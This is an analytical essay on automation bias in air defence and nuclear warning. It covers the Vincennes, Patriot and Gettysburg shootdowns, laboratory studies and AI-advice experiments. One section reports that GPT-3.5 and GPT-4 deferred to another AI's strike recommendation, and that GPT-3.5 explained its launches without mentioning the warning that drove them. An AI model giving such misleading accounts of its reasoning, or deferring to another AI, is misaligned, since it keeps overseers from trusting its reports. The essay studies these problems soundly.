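The Vincennes carried Aegis, a Navy system that tracks aircraft by radar, displays them to the crew and controls the ship's missiles. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The flight was 27 minutes late and left from an airport that Iran's air force also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. The timeline below comes from his report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Distances are in nautical miles.

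| Local time | Data on the Aegis tapes | What the crew said and did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders require for anything taking off from Iran |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The crew checks the airline timetable |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter; another puts "F-14" on the large screen |
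| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; headquarters agrees but wants a warning first; one officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | The captain holds his fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in this minute, a petty officer starts reporting that the aircraft is descending |
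| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet | The captain turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

All 290 people on board died. The aircraft had been climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor. It had not answered the ship's radio warnings, probably because its pilots were busy talking to air traffic controllers on other frequencies.

The label "F-14" came from a mistake with a device for identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a radio query and reads the code that an aircraft's transponder sends back. Military and civilian aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The operator saw a Mode II code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. His readout covered the area he had pointed it at and did not follow the aircraft he had selected on his screen. He left it pointed at the airfield for almost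 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft parked there, because the weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually far. The ship's main computer never linked that code to Flight 655.

The timetable listed the flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the sailor who checked it missed the entry, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late and Dubai was in a different time zone.

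The false reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the petty officer's own console showed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer may have confused altitude with range, which was falling, or may have called out ranges that others heard as altitudes. Navy medical experts offered another explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort the evidence to fit what they expect. Some of the crew later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet at the end of the engagement. Flight 655 was above 12,000 feet when the ship fired, and Fogarty found that the aircraft was at 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

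Captain Will Rogers was watching the gunboats, and the large screens could not display altitude. He relied on the air-warfare officer beside him, who could have checked the altitude on his own console but did not. The officer testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", referring to people he knew to be reliable. Rogers had moved him from the ship's usual air-defence post to sit beside him, leaving a less experienced officer in that post, which removed a second check on the reports.

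Rogers weighed the evidence himself rather than just approving what he heard. He let the aircraft pass the 20-mile mark because it wasn't giving off the radar signals that an attacking fighter might. But F-14s can also attack with their radar off, so the missing signals didn't rule out an attack.

A second approval, from headquarters in Bahrain, added almost nothing because the commander there had no usable live data and could not check what the ship told him. Another American ship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it wasn't heading for his ship, and two of his sailors recalled recognising it as an airliner. Fogarty's timeline does not show either judgment reaching Rogers.

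### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the Vincennes as its example of algorithm aversion. It says that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. It cites *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that makes the same claim.

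Fogarty's report does not support the claim that the crew rejected the software's identification of Flight 655. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The radar operators could not tell how big an aircraft was. People assigned the labels "assumed enemy" and "F-14". The ship also had automatic rules for alerting the crew to threatening aircraft, but nothing triggered them during the engagement. So the software had not identified Flight 655 as either an airliner or a fighter.

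The measurements on the tapes that fitted an airliner, including the steady climb and a Mode III code, were also compatible with an attack. Iranian military aircraft sometimes sent Mode III codes and followed airline routes, which covered at least half of the Gulf. Of the 150 aircraft that American ships had challenged by radio in the previous month, 125 were Iranian military and two were airliners. The crew's suspicion therefore had some basis. But the ships had presumably challenged aircraft that already looked threatening, and airliners were common in the region, with at least 1,775 airline flights crossing the area covered by Oman's controllers in a single week that July.

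The trouble began when an operator trusted a brief machine reading too much, and the crew failed to read measurements that were in front of them. "Algorithm aversion" is therefore the wrong name for this. Automation bias is a little closer, though the machine had not recommended anything. Kahn and colleagues are still right that the ship's computer held better information than the crew acted on. Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied on the computer alone, he "might not have engaged".

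The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much difference accurate reports would have made. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield kept approaching and did not answer. The timing fits both views. Rogers already believed the aircraft was an F-14 but held his fire until about 20 seconds after the reports of a descent began. By then the aircraft was also nearing a range of ten miles, where his defences would start to become less effective.

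Crowe had a stake in the matter because, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out, he had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its corridor. The crew's errors had passed up the chain of command to Crowe, the country's top military officer, and he repeated them.

A system can work as designed and still make errors easy to commit and hard to notice. Fogarty called Aegis's performance excellent, but he also recommended looking at ways to show altitude on the large screens and to make the IFF readout follow the selected aircraft. Either change might have exposed one of the crew's mistakes. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, which relied on leaks, was only partly fair in reporting that the investigation blamed the operators and cleared Aegis.

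### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was used mainly to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a battery's radar. In March a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its crew of two, after the system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile. In April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system classified the jet as a ballistic missile.

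The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire at the Tornado. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad, and the jet did not answer the battery's IFF query, probably because its transponder had failed. The crew had trained to recognise generic threats and had little practice spotting false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

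The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found a wider set of causes. The encrypted form of IFF that should have protected both aircraft "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Batteries received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and its crews had learned to trust the software. The panel thought this approach suited a heavy missile attack but not the war the crews faced, in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending.

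As with nuclear alarms, a small error rate did serious damage because real targets were rare. Patriot crews mistakenly shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. But Breaking Defense counts only 11 Patriot launches in the war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were aimed at friendly aircraft.

Human approval did not prevent these errors. According to Kahn and colleagues (2024), Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, meaning that the software identified threats and a person had to decide whether to fire. In those cases, the person confirmed an incorrect classification. The F/A-18 case is more troubling because, according to Breaking Defense, it happened after the Army had introduced new safety measures to put people firmly in control.

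It is harder to say how far the crews were biased. The system was right about most of the targets they fired on, and real missiles would have left them little time. An operator who sees a missile symbol, gets no IFF reply and cannot reach anyone with better data has few grounds for doubt. The strongest evidence of excessive trust is the British finding that waiting, which the crew could have done without new equipment, would probably have helped.

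The Patriot batteries were also at risk. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that a Patriot system also mistakenly tracked another American fighter. The pilot, who had a warning of his own to interpret, mistook the battery for an enemy one and bombed its radar.

### Army trust and Navy caution

The 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues compares how the Army ran Patriot and how the Navy runs Aegis. The two systems can do much the same things. Each lets people identify every aircraft by hand, lets software pick out threats for a person to engage, or fires by itself unless a person intervenes. The services chose to use them differently:

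| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Official guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several trained sailors identify each aircraft, even when the software could |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills at the expense of judgment | Manuals stress the sailors' own responsibility and warn that equipment fails |
| Shootdown discussed | Two allied aircraft, 2003 | Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 |

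The brief concludes that an organisation can build automation bias into its rules, and that favouring human judgment doesn't eliminate accidents. Both conclusions are sensible, but comparing Patriot with Aegis cannot show how much difference the doctrine made. Patriot crews were mainly watching for ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion than most aircraft do, so the Army had a reason to automate more. There were also too few accidents to show which approach is safer.

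The Navy's caution about its equipment did not always make its crews slower to shoot. A 1991 training manual quoted in the brief warns that IFF may be faulty and advises sending aircraft to take a closer look. But if time is short and the correct reply does not come, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A sailor who follows this advice would still fire on a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed, despite knowing that the equipment may be faulty.

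John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, put more emphasis on training. He wrote that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is set to. On this view, requiring a human to approve each shot guarantees very little unless the crew can recognise the machine's mistakes.

### USS Gettysburg

The Navy repeated parts of the Vincennes disaster in 2024. Early on 22 December, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group that had been attacking the carrier's escorts. The first jet's two crew members ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that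 the Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

This time the ship's systems really were unreliable. Its IFF had failed repeatedly, as had Link 16, the radio network through which American ships and aircraft share their positions. According to the investigation, the sailors on duty believed both were working. They also thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and the two jets appeared on their displays as "unknown". An aircraft that doesn't answer is suspicious if IFF is working, but its silence means almost nothing if IFF is broken. Nobody had told the crew about the fault, so they could not interpret the missing reply correctly.

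Other protections failed that night. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes radar trouble on the aircraft that should have given the fleet a view from above. The Gettysburg had reduced its own radar coverage while a helicopter landed. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had no part in planning that day's strikes.

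Someone on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Air Force Times. Rogers had less time than that to make his whole decision in 1988. A human supervisor can intervene only if a warning reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to act.

Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, given what his crew had told him. The Gettysburg investigators judged the ship's captain much more harshly, calling his decision to shoot "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him and "neither responsible nor prudent". Under the later standard, Rogers would probably have been judged more harshly too, since his ship's consoles showed the airliner climbing. The later standard is better for judging whether a human approval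 amounts to control, because it depends on whether the person could have found the error, while Fogarty's depends mostly on whether the person was sincere and had a reason to fire.

The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, some of which affected other ships. In a statement from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, Admiral James Kilby emphasised "investing in our people". Both responses make sense, because better software might have identified the jets, and a crew that knew the software was failing might not have fired.

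### How far the comparison reaches

Air-defence crews and nuclear warning officers face some of the same problems. They have minutes to act, real attacks are rare and a missed one could kill them. But the differences matter at least as much:

| | These air-defence cases | US nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A ship's captain or a battery's crew | The president |
| Time to decide | About one to four minutes | Perhaps six minutes or less in a surprise attack; hours or days in a regional war |
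| Checks | Colleagues in the same room, and sometimes a headquarters without live data | Several command centres, two kinds of sensor and a conference call |
| Cost of waiting | Losing the ship or battery | Losing silo-based missiles, while submarines at sea survive |
| Cost of a mistaken shot | An aircraft and the people in it | Possibly a nuclear war |

American officers rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking the sensors. Rogers had a similar check available on the consoles around him and on USS Sides, but nobody used it. Headquarters approved his plan without adding any new information. The number of people in a chain therefore matters less than whether any of them looks at separate evidence.

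The Vincennes shootdown also shows the danger of combining intelligence with sensor data. Intelligence reports had warned of a possible Iranian attack over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Rogers's air-warfare officer admitted that both had influenced his judgment. A mistaken strategic warning could affect nuclear officers' judgment in the same way.

The Vincennes case suggests that putting people in charge of every step is not enough. People labelled the aircraft, interpreted its movements, advised the captain and turned the firing key. The ship would have met even the broader Western pledge, which also covers the actions that inform a decision. Yet people made the most damaging errors while interpreting the computer's data for the captain, which is work that critics of AI want to keep in human hands. Their worry about machines is still reasonable,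 since the Patriot errors began in software. But a useful rule for nuclear warning would also have to specify which data an officer must look at before passing on an assessment.

Nuclear commanders could follow a stricter rule than Rogers, who believed he might lose his ship if he waited much longer. A president who waits until independent sources agree would still have submarines to retaliate with. That makes it reasonable to require separate sources to agree before anyone recommends a launch, even though a ship's captain may sometimes have to fire without such agreement.

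## Laboratory studies of people using automated aids under time pressure

Investigators can establish what a crew did before a shootdown, but not how the same crew would have performed without the automated aid. Psychologists can make that comparison in a laboratory. The idea of automation bias comes largely from experiments in the 1990s, in which students and pilots flew simulated aircraft with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong.

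### An assistant that was right 88 times in 100

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Over eight flights of about eight minutes each, each student had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had a program that announced these events and told them what to press. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the program was fallible and that the map and gauges were always right.

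| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Over all 100 events, the aided students did better than the unaided ones. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the journal article on this work, reports that the unaided students outperformed the aided ones, but that is true only of the events the aid got wrong.

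But the students, who were supposed to check the program, scored less than one point higher than it would have scored alone. The program was right 88 times and wrong 12 times. The students corrected between five and six of its mistakes but lost about five points on events it had handled correctly.

People's stated opinion of a machine is a poor guide to how they will use it. On average, the students guessed that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent for both announcements and instructions. Yet only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

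If these rates held for other aids, an aid that was wrong in fewer than about a fifth of events would still reduce the total number of errors. That is a good reason to put such aids in cockpits. A nuclear command can't treat all errors as equal, because one wrongly confirmed attack could matter more than any number of routine events handled well.

### Failing to look

A student who followed a wrong instruction might not have looked at the gauges, or might have looked and believed the program anyway. Skitka tried to separate these explanations by asking 70 students to imagine flying an airliner after a loud bang. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. In each of 18 versions of the problem, the students learned how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down.

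As a group, the students showed no preference for the computer, although some leaned consistently towards it and others towards the gauges. They usually followed whichever source was more reliable, whether the nearest airport was close or far away. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges. This is plausible, although a written puzzle that states the odds is much easier than a busy screen.

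*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people don't consult the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about it and still follow the machine. The paper describes an earlier simulator study in which 75 per cent of pilots shut down the wrong engine on the advice of an automated checklist, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional one. The cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, but the percentages alone don't show how many pilots had looked at them.

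Putting raw sensor data next to the software's assessment in a warning centre, and requiring officers to read it, should help a good deal if officers mostly fail to look at the data, but much less if they look and still defer to the software.

### From analysis to choice

Researchers often divide automation into four stages. For nuclear warning they would look roughly like this:

| Stage | What the machine does | Nuclear example |
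|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Selects and filters information | Deleting false missile tracks |
| Analysing | Combines the information into an assessment | Estimating the chance that an attack is real |
| Choosing | Recommends or selects an action | Ranking retaliatory strikes |
| Acting | Carries the action out | Sending the launch order |

A machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. At the third stage, it might list several options, recommend one, or select one and proceed unless a person objects.

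A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that had compared different amounts of automation. Its main finding was that more automation improved performance and reduced workload while the automation worked, but performance suffered more when the automation failed. This is known as the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The summary given here is from *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the meta-analysis.

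The meta-analysis reported this as a rank correlation, which runs from −1, if every increase in automation came with worse performance, to +1, if every increase came with better performance. Across all the experiments, the average was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it failed. In the six experiments that compared automated analysis with automated choice, the figures were +0.68 and −0.90. People who had been choosing for themselves were apparently much better prepared to take over when the automation failed.

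The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it appears, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown. A breakdown, in which the aid stops working and people have to do the task by hand, also differs somewhat from a nuclear false alarm, in which the machine keeps working but gives a wrong answer.

In 2007, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had 18 participants match friendly units to enemy targets in a simulated command-and-control task, using an aid that was right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. Some versions of the aid only organised the information, while others recommended decisions. Participants decided faster when the aid was right. When the 80 per cent aid was wrong, accuracy fell more with recommendations than with organised information. When the 60 per cent aid was wrong, both kinds of help hurt performance.

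Cummings, an engineer, found a similar problem while working on software for redirecting the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. In tests of a simple mock-up, controllers showed signs of automation bias and did not always perform better with more automation.

These results count against a pledge that covers only the leader's decision, such as the one Biden and Xi made in Lima. Such a pledge still allows software to recommend a choice, and the experiments suggest that the danger rises most steeply when software does so.

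The laboratory studies are somewhat more reassuring about software that only analyses. But analysis is hard to separate from choice in nuclear warning, because checklists specify the response. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command ordered its crews to their aircraft two minutes after missiles appeared on a screen, although no machine had recommended it. A government might therefore be wrong to conclude from the studies that AI may merge sensor data as long as it never ranks strikes.

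### Why people miss the errors of a dependable machine

Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was "constantly highly accurate" than with one whose accuracy varied. They infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely.

That may well be right, but the constant aid was both steadier and more accurate on average, so the comparison changes two things at once. Seeing a machine get worse from time to time reminds users to check it, and they might not get that reminder from one that was always mediocre.

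Checking an automated aid takes effort, and people learn from experience whether it is worthwhile. Someone who checks 50 alerts from a machine that is wrong one time in ten will find about five errors. If the machine is wrong one time in 1,000, the same person has about a 5 per cent chance of finding any, and after a few weeks checking feels like a waste of time.

Relying on the machine without checking it may even be sensible. Checking is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the machine is wrong, *L* is the harm from an error that gets through, and *c* is the burden of checking. A student in a simulator loses almost nothing from an error, so ignoring the gauges is justified when *p* is small. For a nuclear alarm, *L* is so large that checking is nearly always worthwhile, even with an excellent machine. But officers learn their habits on ordinary shifts,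 when the reports are routine and little depends on any one of them.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller*, found that controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one, but performed significantly worse when the aid was imperfect. With the imperfect aid, they also felt more confident about doing the job without it, seemingly because seeing it fail reminded them that they could manage on their own.

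### What happened when researchers tried to fix it

Nearly 60 governments have endorsed a declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce automation bias. Skitka tested training and several other remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. The students did the same flight task, in which the aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Only specific training significantly reduced how often students followed the aid's wrong instructions. Students who got the normal training instructions followed an average of 3.8 of the six wrong ones. Those told about automation bias and how to avoid it followed 2.6, which is still more than four in ten. Those told only that they must verify everything followed 3.3, which was not a significant improvement. Adding the word "Verify" to every message on the screen had no effect. None of these measures reduced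 the number of events that students missed because the aid did not alert them.

Skitka found that adding a second person made no significant difference either. On average, the students missed about 31 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31 per cent independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time. One explanation for the pairs' results is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when other people share a task.

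This was a hard test of teamwork because the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to solve and only the pilots could press the buttons. Officers in a command centre also have other duties, though. A parallel study at NASA's Ames Research Center found that two-person crews of real pilots also made these errors, but it had no comparison group of pilots flying alone.

The results on accountability are mixed. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in *Automation Bias* and found that making them formally accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to say so. In a later experiment by the same group, students made fewer errors when held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Perhaps the pilots already felt as responsible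 as an experimenter could make them feel. If so, the same would probably be true of nuclear warning officers.

Heavy workload tends to worsen automation bias, which researchers used to see mainly as a problem of divided attention. But a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, also found it in people with only one task, such as doctors reading heart traces or looking for cancer on scans. Giving a warning officer fewer duties is a good idea, but it won't remove the bias.

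Little direct evidence exists on the effects of time pressure, although it comes up often in the nuclear debate. In an experiment on planning Tomahawk strikes, people under time pressure used the software significantly more often, but the way they solved the problem did not change significantly. Greater use does not by itself show that people trusted the software too much, since a good tool is most valuable when there is no time to work by hand.

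Jovchevski and colleagues argue that operators' errors should not count as automation bias if the operators could not reasonably have verified the machine's output in the time they had. They hold whoever set up the work that way responsible. On this view, a president who accepts a false assessment after a 30-second briefing may not be biased, and he would need more time or better evidence, because training would not fix the problem.

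### Professionals and a once-in-a-career alarm

Most of the participants in these experiments were students with a few minutes or hours of practice. Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used participants other than students. When they looked separately at studies with professionals or military personnel, they found little evidence of the lumberjack effect.

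Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operators on realistic problems in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The operators were no worse at dealing with failures when more of their procedures were automated.

The reply from Wickens and colleagues is convincing on the main point. In the simulator, a plant valve failed while the software guiding the operators kept working properly, so it is not surprising that the software helped them manage the fault. To test whether operators would catch the software's own errors, the experimenters would have had to introduce some. The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them less involved, but Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled whether the effect holds in complex real workplaces.

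Bad advice can mislead professionals too. The air traffic controllers did worse with an imperfect aid. In a 2023 study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists at all levels of experience less accurate in reading mammograms. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the suggestions, but Mosier's group found that among pilots, the experienced ones missed more events.

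The rarity of nuclear alarms is harder to allow for. In Skitka's first experiment, the aid made 12 mistakes in 67 minutes, whereas a warning officer might meet one serious false alarm in a career. Officers would have had far less practice than the students at catching the aid's mistakes, which suggests that they would do worse. But the students also got dozens of correct prompts an hour, and responding to them became routine. An alarm that nobody on the shift has seen before is not routine, and the officers of 1979 and 1980 responded to theirs by checking the sensors. So the laboratory results probably apply better to the everyday filtering and summarising of data than to a warning of 200 missiles.

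Unlike Petrov in 1983, the students had gauges in plain view that they knew were always right, which made their task easier. The automation they used was also much simpler than a modern AI system.

A nuclear command could get better evidence by planting false alarms in its exercises and counting how many its officers catch. But the results would probably overstate how many false alarms officers would catch on an ordinary shift, because people check more carefully when they expect planted errors.

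## Experiments with soldiers, cadets and the public on AI advice

The students in the flight simulators used a simple aid that nobody had described to them as intelligent. More recent experiments gave people supposed AI advice in fictional military scenarios, one of which could end in a nuclear strike. Some found that people trusted the AI too much, and others that they trusted it too little or ignored it. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers compared the AI with different things.

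### A simulated crisis with North Korea

The experiment closest to a nuclear decision is in an undergraduate thesis, Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*. Tao asked 113 people to imagine five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each one they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear attack and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

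One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that Tao had manipulated, but that they believed came from a language model trained on military data. The first four assessments were all reasonable for one of these groups, while the other group saw one that was far too high for a calm situation. In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look alarming, but the assessment put the chance of an attack at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

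| Group | Share who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI with a clean record | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

With 113 participants, these percentages fit groups of 34, 35 and 44 people, in which three, 11 and four people launched. The effect of the AI with a clean record is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. A rough 95 per cent range for the difference between the first two groups is 5 to 41 percentage points. If the figures were exactly right, a warning system with this AI would have to cut false alarms by a factor of about 3.6 to make up for the extra trust.

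Some of that trust may have been reasonable, because the AI had done well all four times. But it used the same 25 indicators that the participants could see, so it had no extra information to justify its alarm.

The AI gave both an estimate and a recommendation, so the experiment can't show which of them influenced people's decisions. Across all five crises, people tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61 per cent. Anyone who believed the AI's estimate of 67 per cent would have passed that point without the recommendation.

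Tao's experiment also had no group that received the same advice from a human. Tao acknowledges that people might have followed a human expert just as readily. In that case, replacing human analysts with AI would not make leaders defer more to the advice they receive, and the main question would be whether the AI or the analysts made fewer mistakes.

About 68 per cent of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, and the main result depends on a single scenario. The participants had to decide whether to attack before the enemy did. Tao compares their situation to Petrov's, but Petrov had to judge whether missiles were already in the air. The experiment is therefore a better guide to strategic warning than to a missile alarm.

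Tao lists reasons why real leaders might defer to AI advice less than the study's participants did, and reasons why they might defer more, but doesn't claim to know which are stronger. Leaders might defer less because they would probably make more effort when millions of lives were at stake, and because they may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. They might defer more because they would be under greater stress, and because a real system could use thousands of indicators that nobody had time to read.

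### Language models in the leader's place

Tao also ran the whole exercise with two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in place of the human participants. Each model completed it ten times under each of the three conditions. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from an AI with a clean record, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. Both launched much less often when the advising AI had failed earlier.

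These models are now several generations old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. Running one model ten times is also more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people. Still, unlike the human experiments, the result raises the possibility that one AI system may defer to another. If a command used one model to assess the sensor data and a second to review the assessment, officers might see two systems agreeing when only one had judged the evidence. Tao recommends running such systems separately and never feeding one's output into the other.

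GPT-3.5's explanations were also misleading. For five of its nine launches, they cited the indicators without mentioning the AI's warning, although GPT-3.5 had never launched on the same indicators without that warning.

### Showing people a failure

The 9.1 per cent is the most encouraging result in the thesis, because it shows that a single bad assessment during practice brought launches back to about the level of the group without AI. Telling Skitka's students about automation bias had helped much less, perhaps because people learn more from seeing a machine fail than from hearing that it can.

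It's less clear what Tao's participants learned. They may have become better at judging the AI's advice, or they may have stopped listening to it. The fifth crisis can't show which, because ignoring the AI was the right thing to do. To find out, Tao would have needed another crisis in which the AI was right and the participants' first impression was wrong. Earlier research on algorithm aversion found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperforms them.

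An AI that fails in one of four cases also deserves much less trust than one that never fails. A real warning system should fail far less often, so officers trained with a realistic failure rate might see no failures in a whole course. Trainers could add extra failures and tell officers they had done so. But no one knows whether the effect would last through months of routine shifts, since Tao's participants faced the fifth crisis within minutes.

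### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger survey with a simpler task, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the shape of their wings and tails, then played ten rounds, each limited to ten or seven seconds.

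After answering, participants usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

People who knew very little about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with some knowledge and experience of AI, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it.

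The pattern suggests that a short course on AI could make an officer rely on it more. But the survey compared different people at one moment, and people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways, so it does not show that teaching people about AI would change their reliance on it as the curve suggests. The upper end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

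Changing an answer could be reasonable, because the advice was often right and participants had done little better than guessing in the practice rounds. They had identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5.

People changed their answers most often for a human when the adviser had supposedly been through extensive testing, but more often for an AI when the adviser was supposedly still being tested.

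### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the AI's advice by looking carefully at the picture.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Both percentages are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model gives rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

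The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. These percentages are probably far too high. The paper describes them as covering only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but its counts suggest that they cover all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 702 members of the public played five easier rounds each and should have received AI advice in four-ninths of them, or 1,560 rounds, which is close to the paper's count of 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives 524 rounds, and the paper counts 516.

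So the paper seems to have counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the person. Someone who was already right and kept the same answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. The figures for automation bias don't have this problem, because there were only two possible answers and anyone who switched to the wrong one must have been right before.

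The difference between cadets and the public is therefore fairly well established, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets were better at the task, answering 77 per cent correctly in practice, against 52 per cent for the public, so they had more reason to trust their own judgement. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. But the public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI's mistakes, and the cadets answered three years later. Kahn and colleagues think military education helped, but accept that they cannot prove it.

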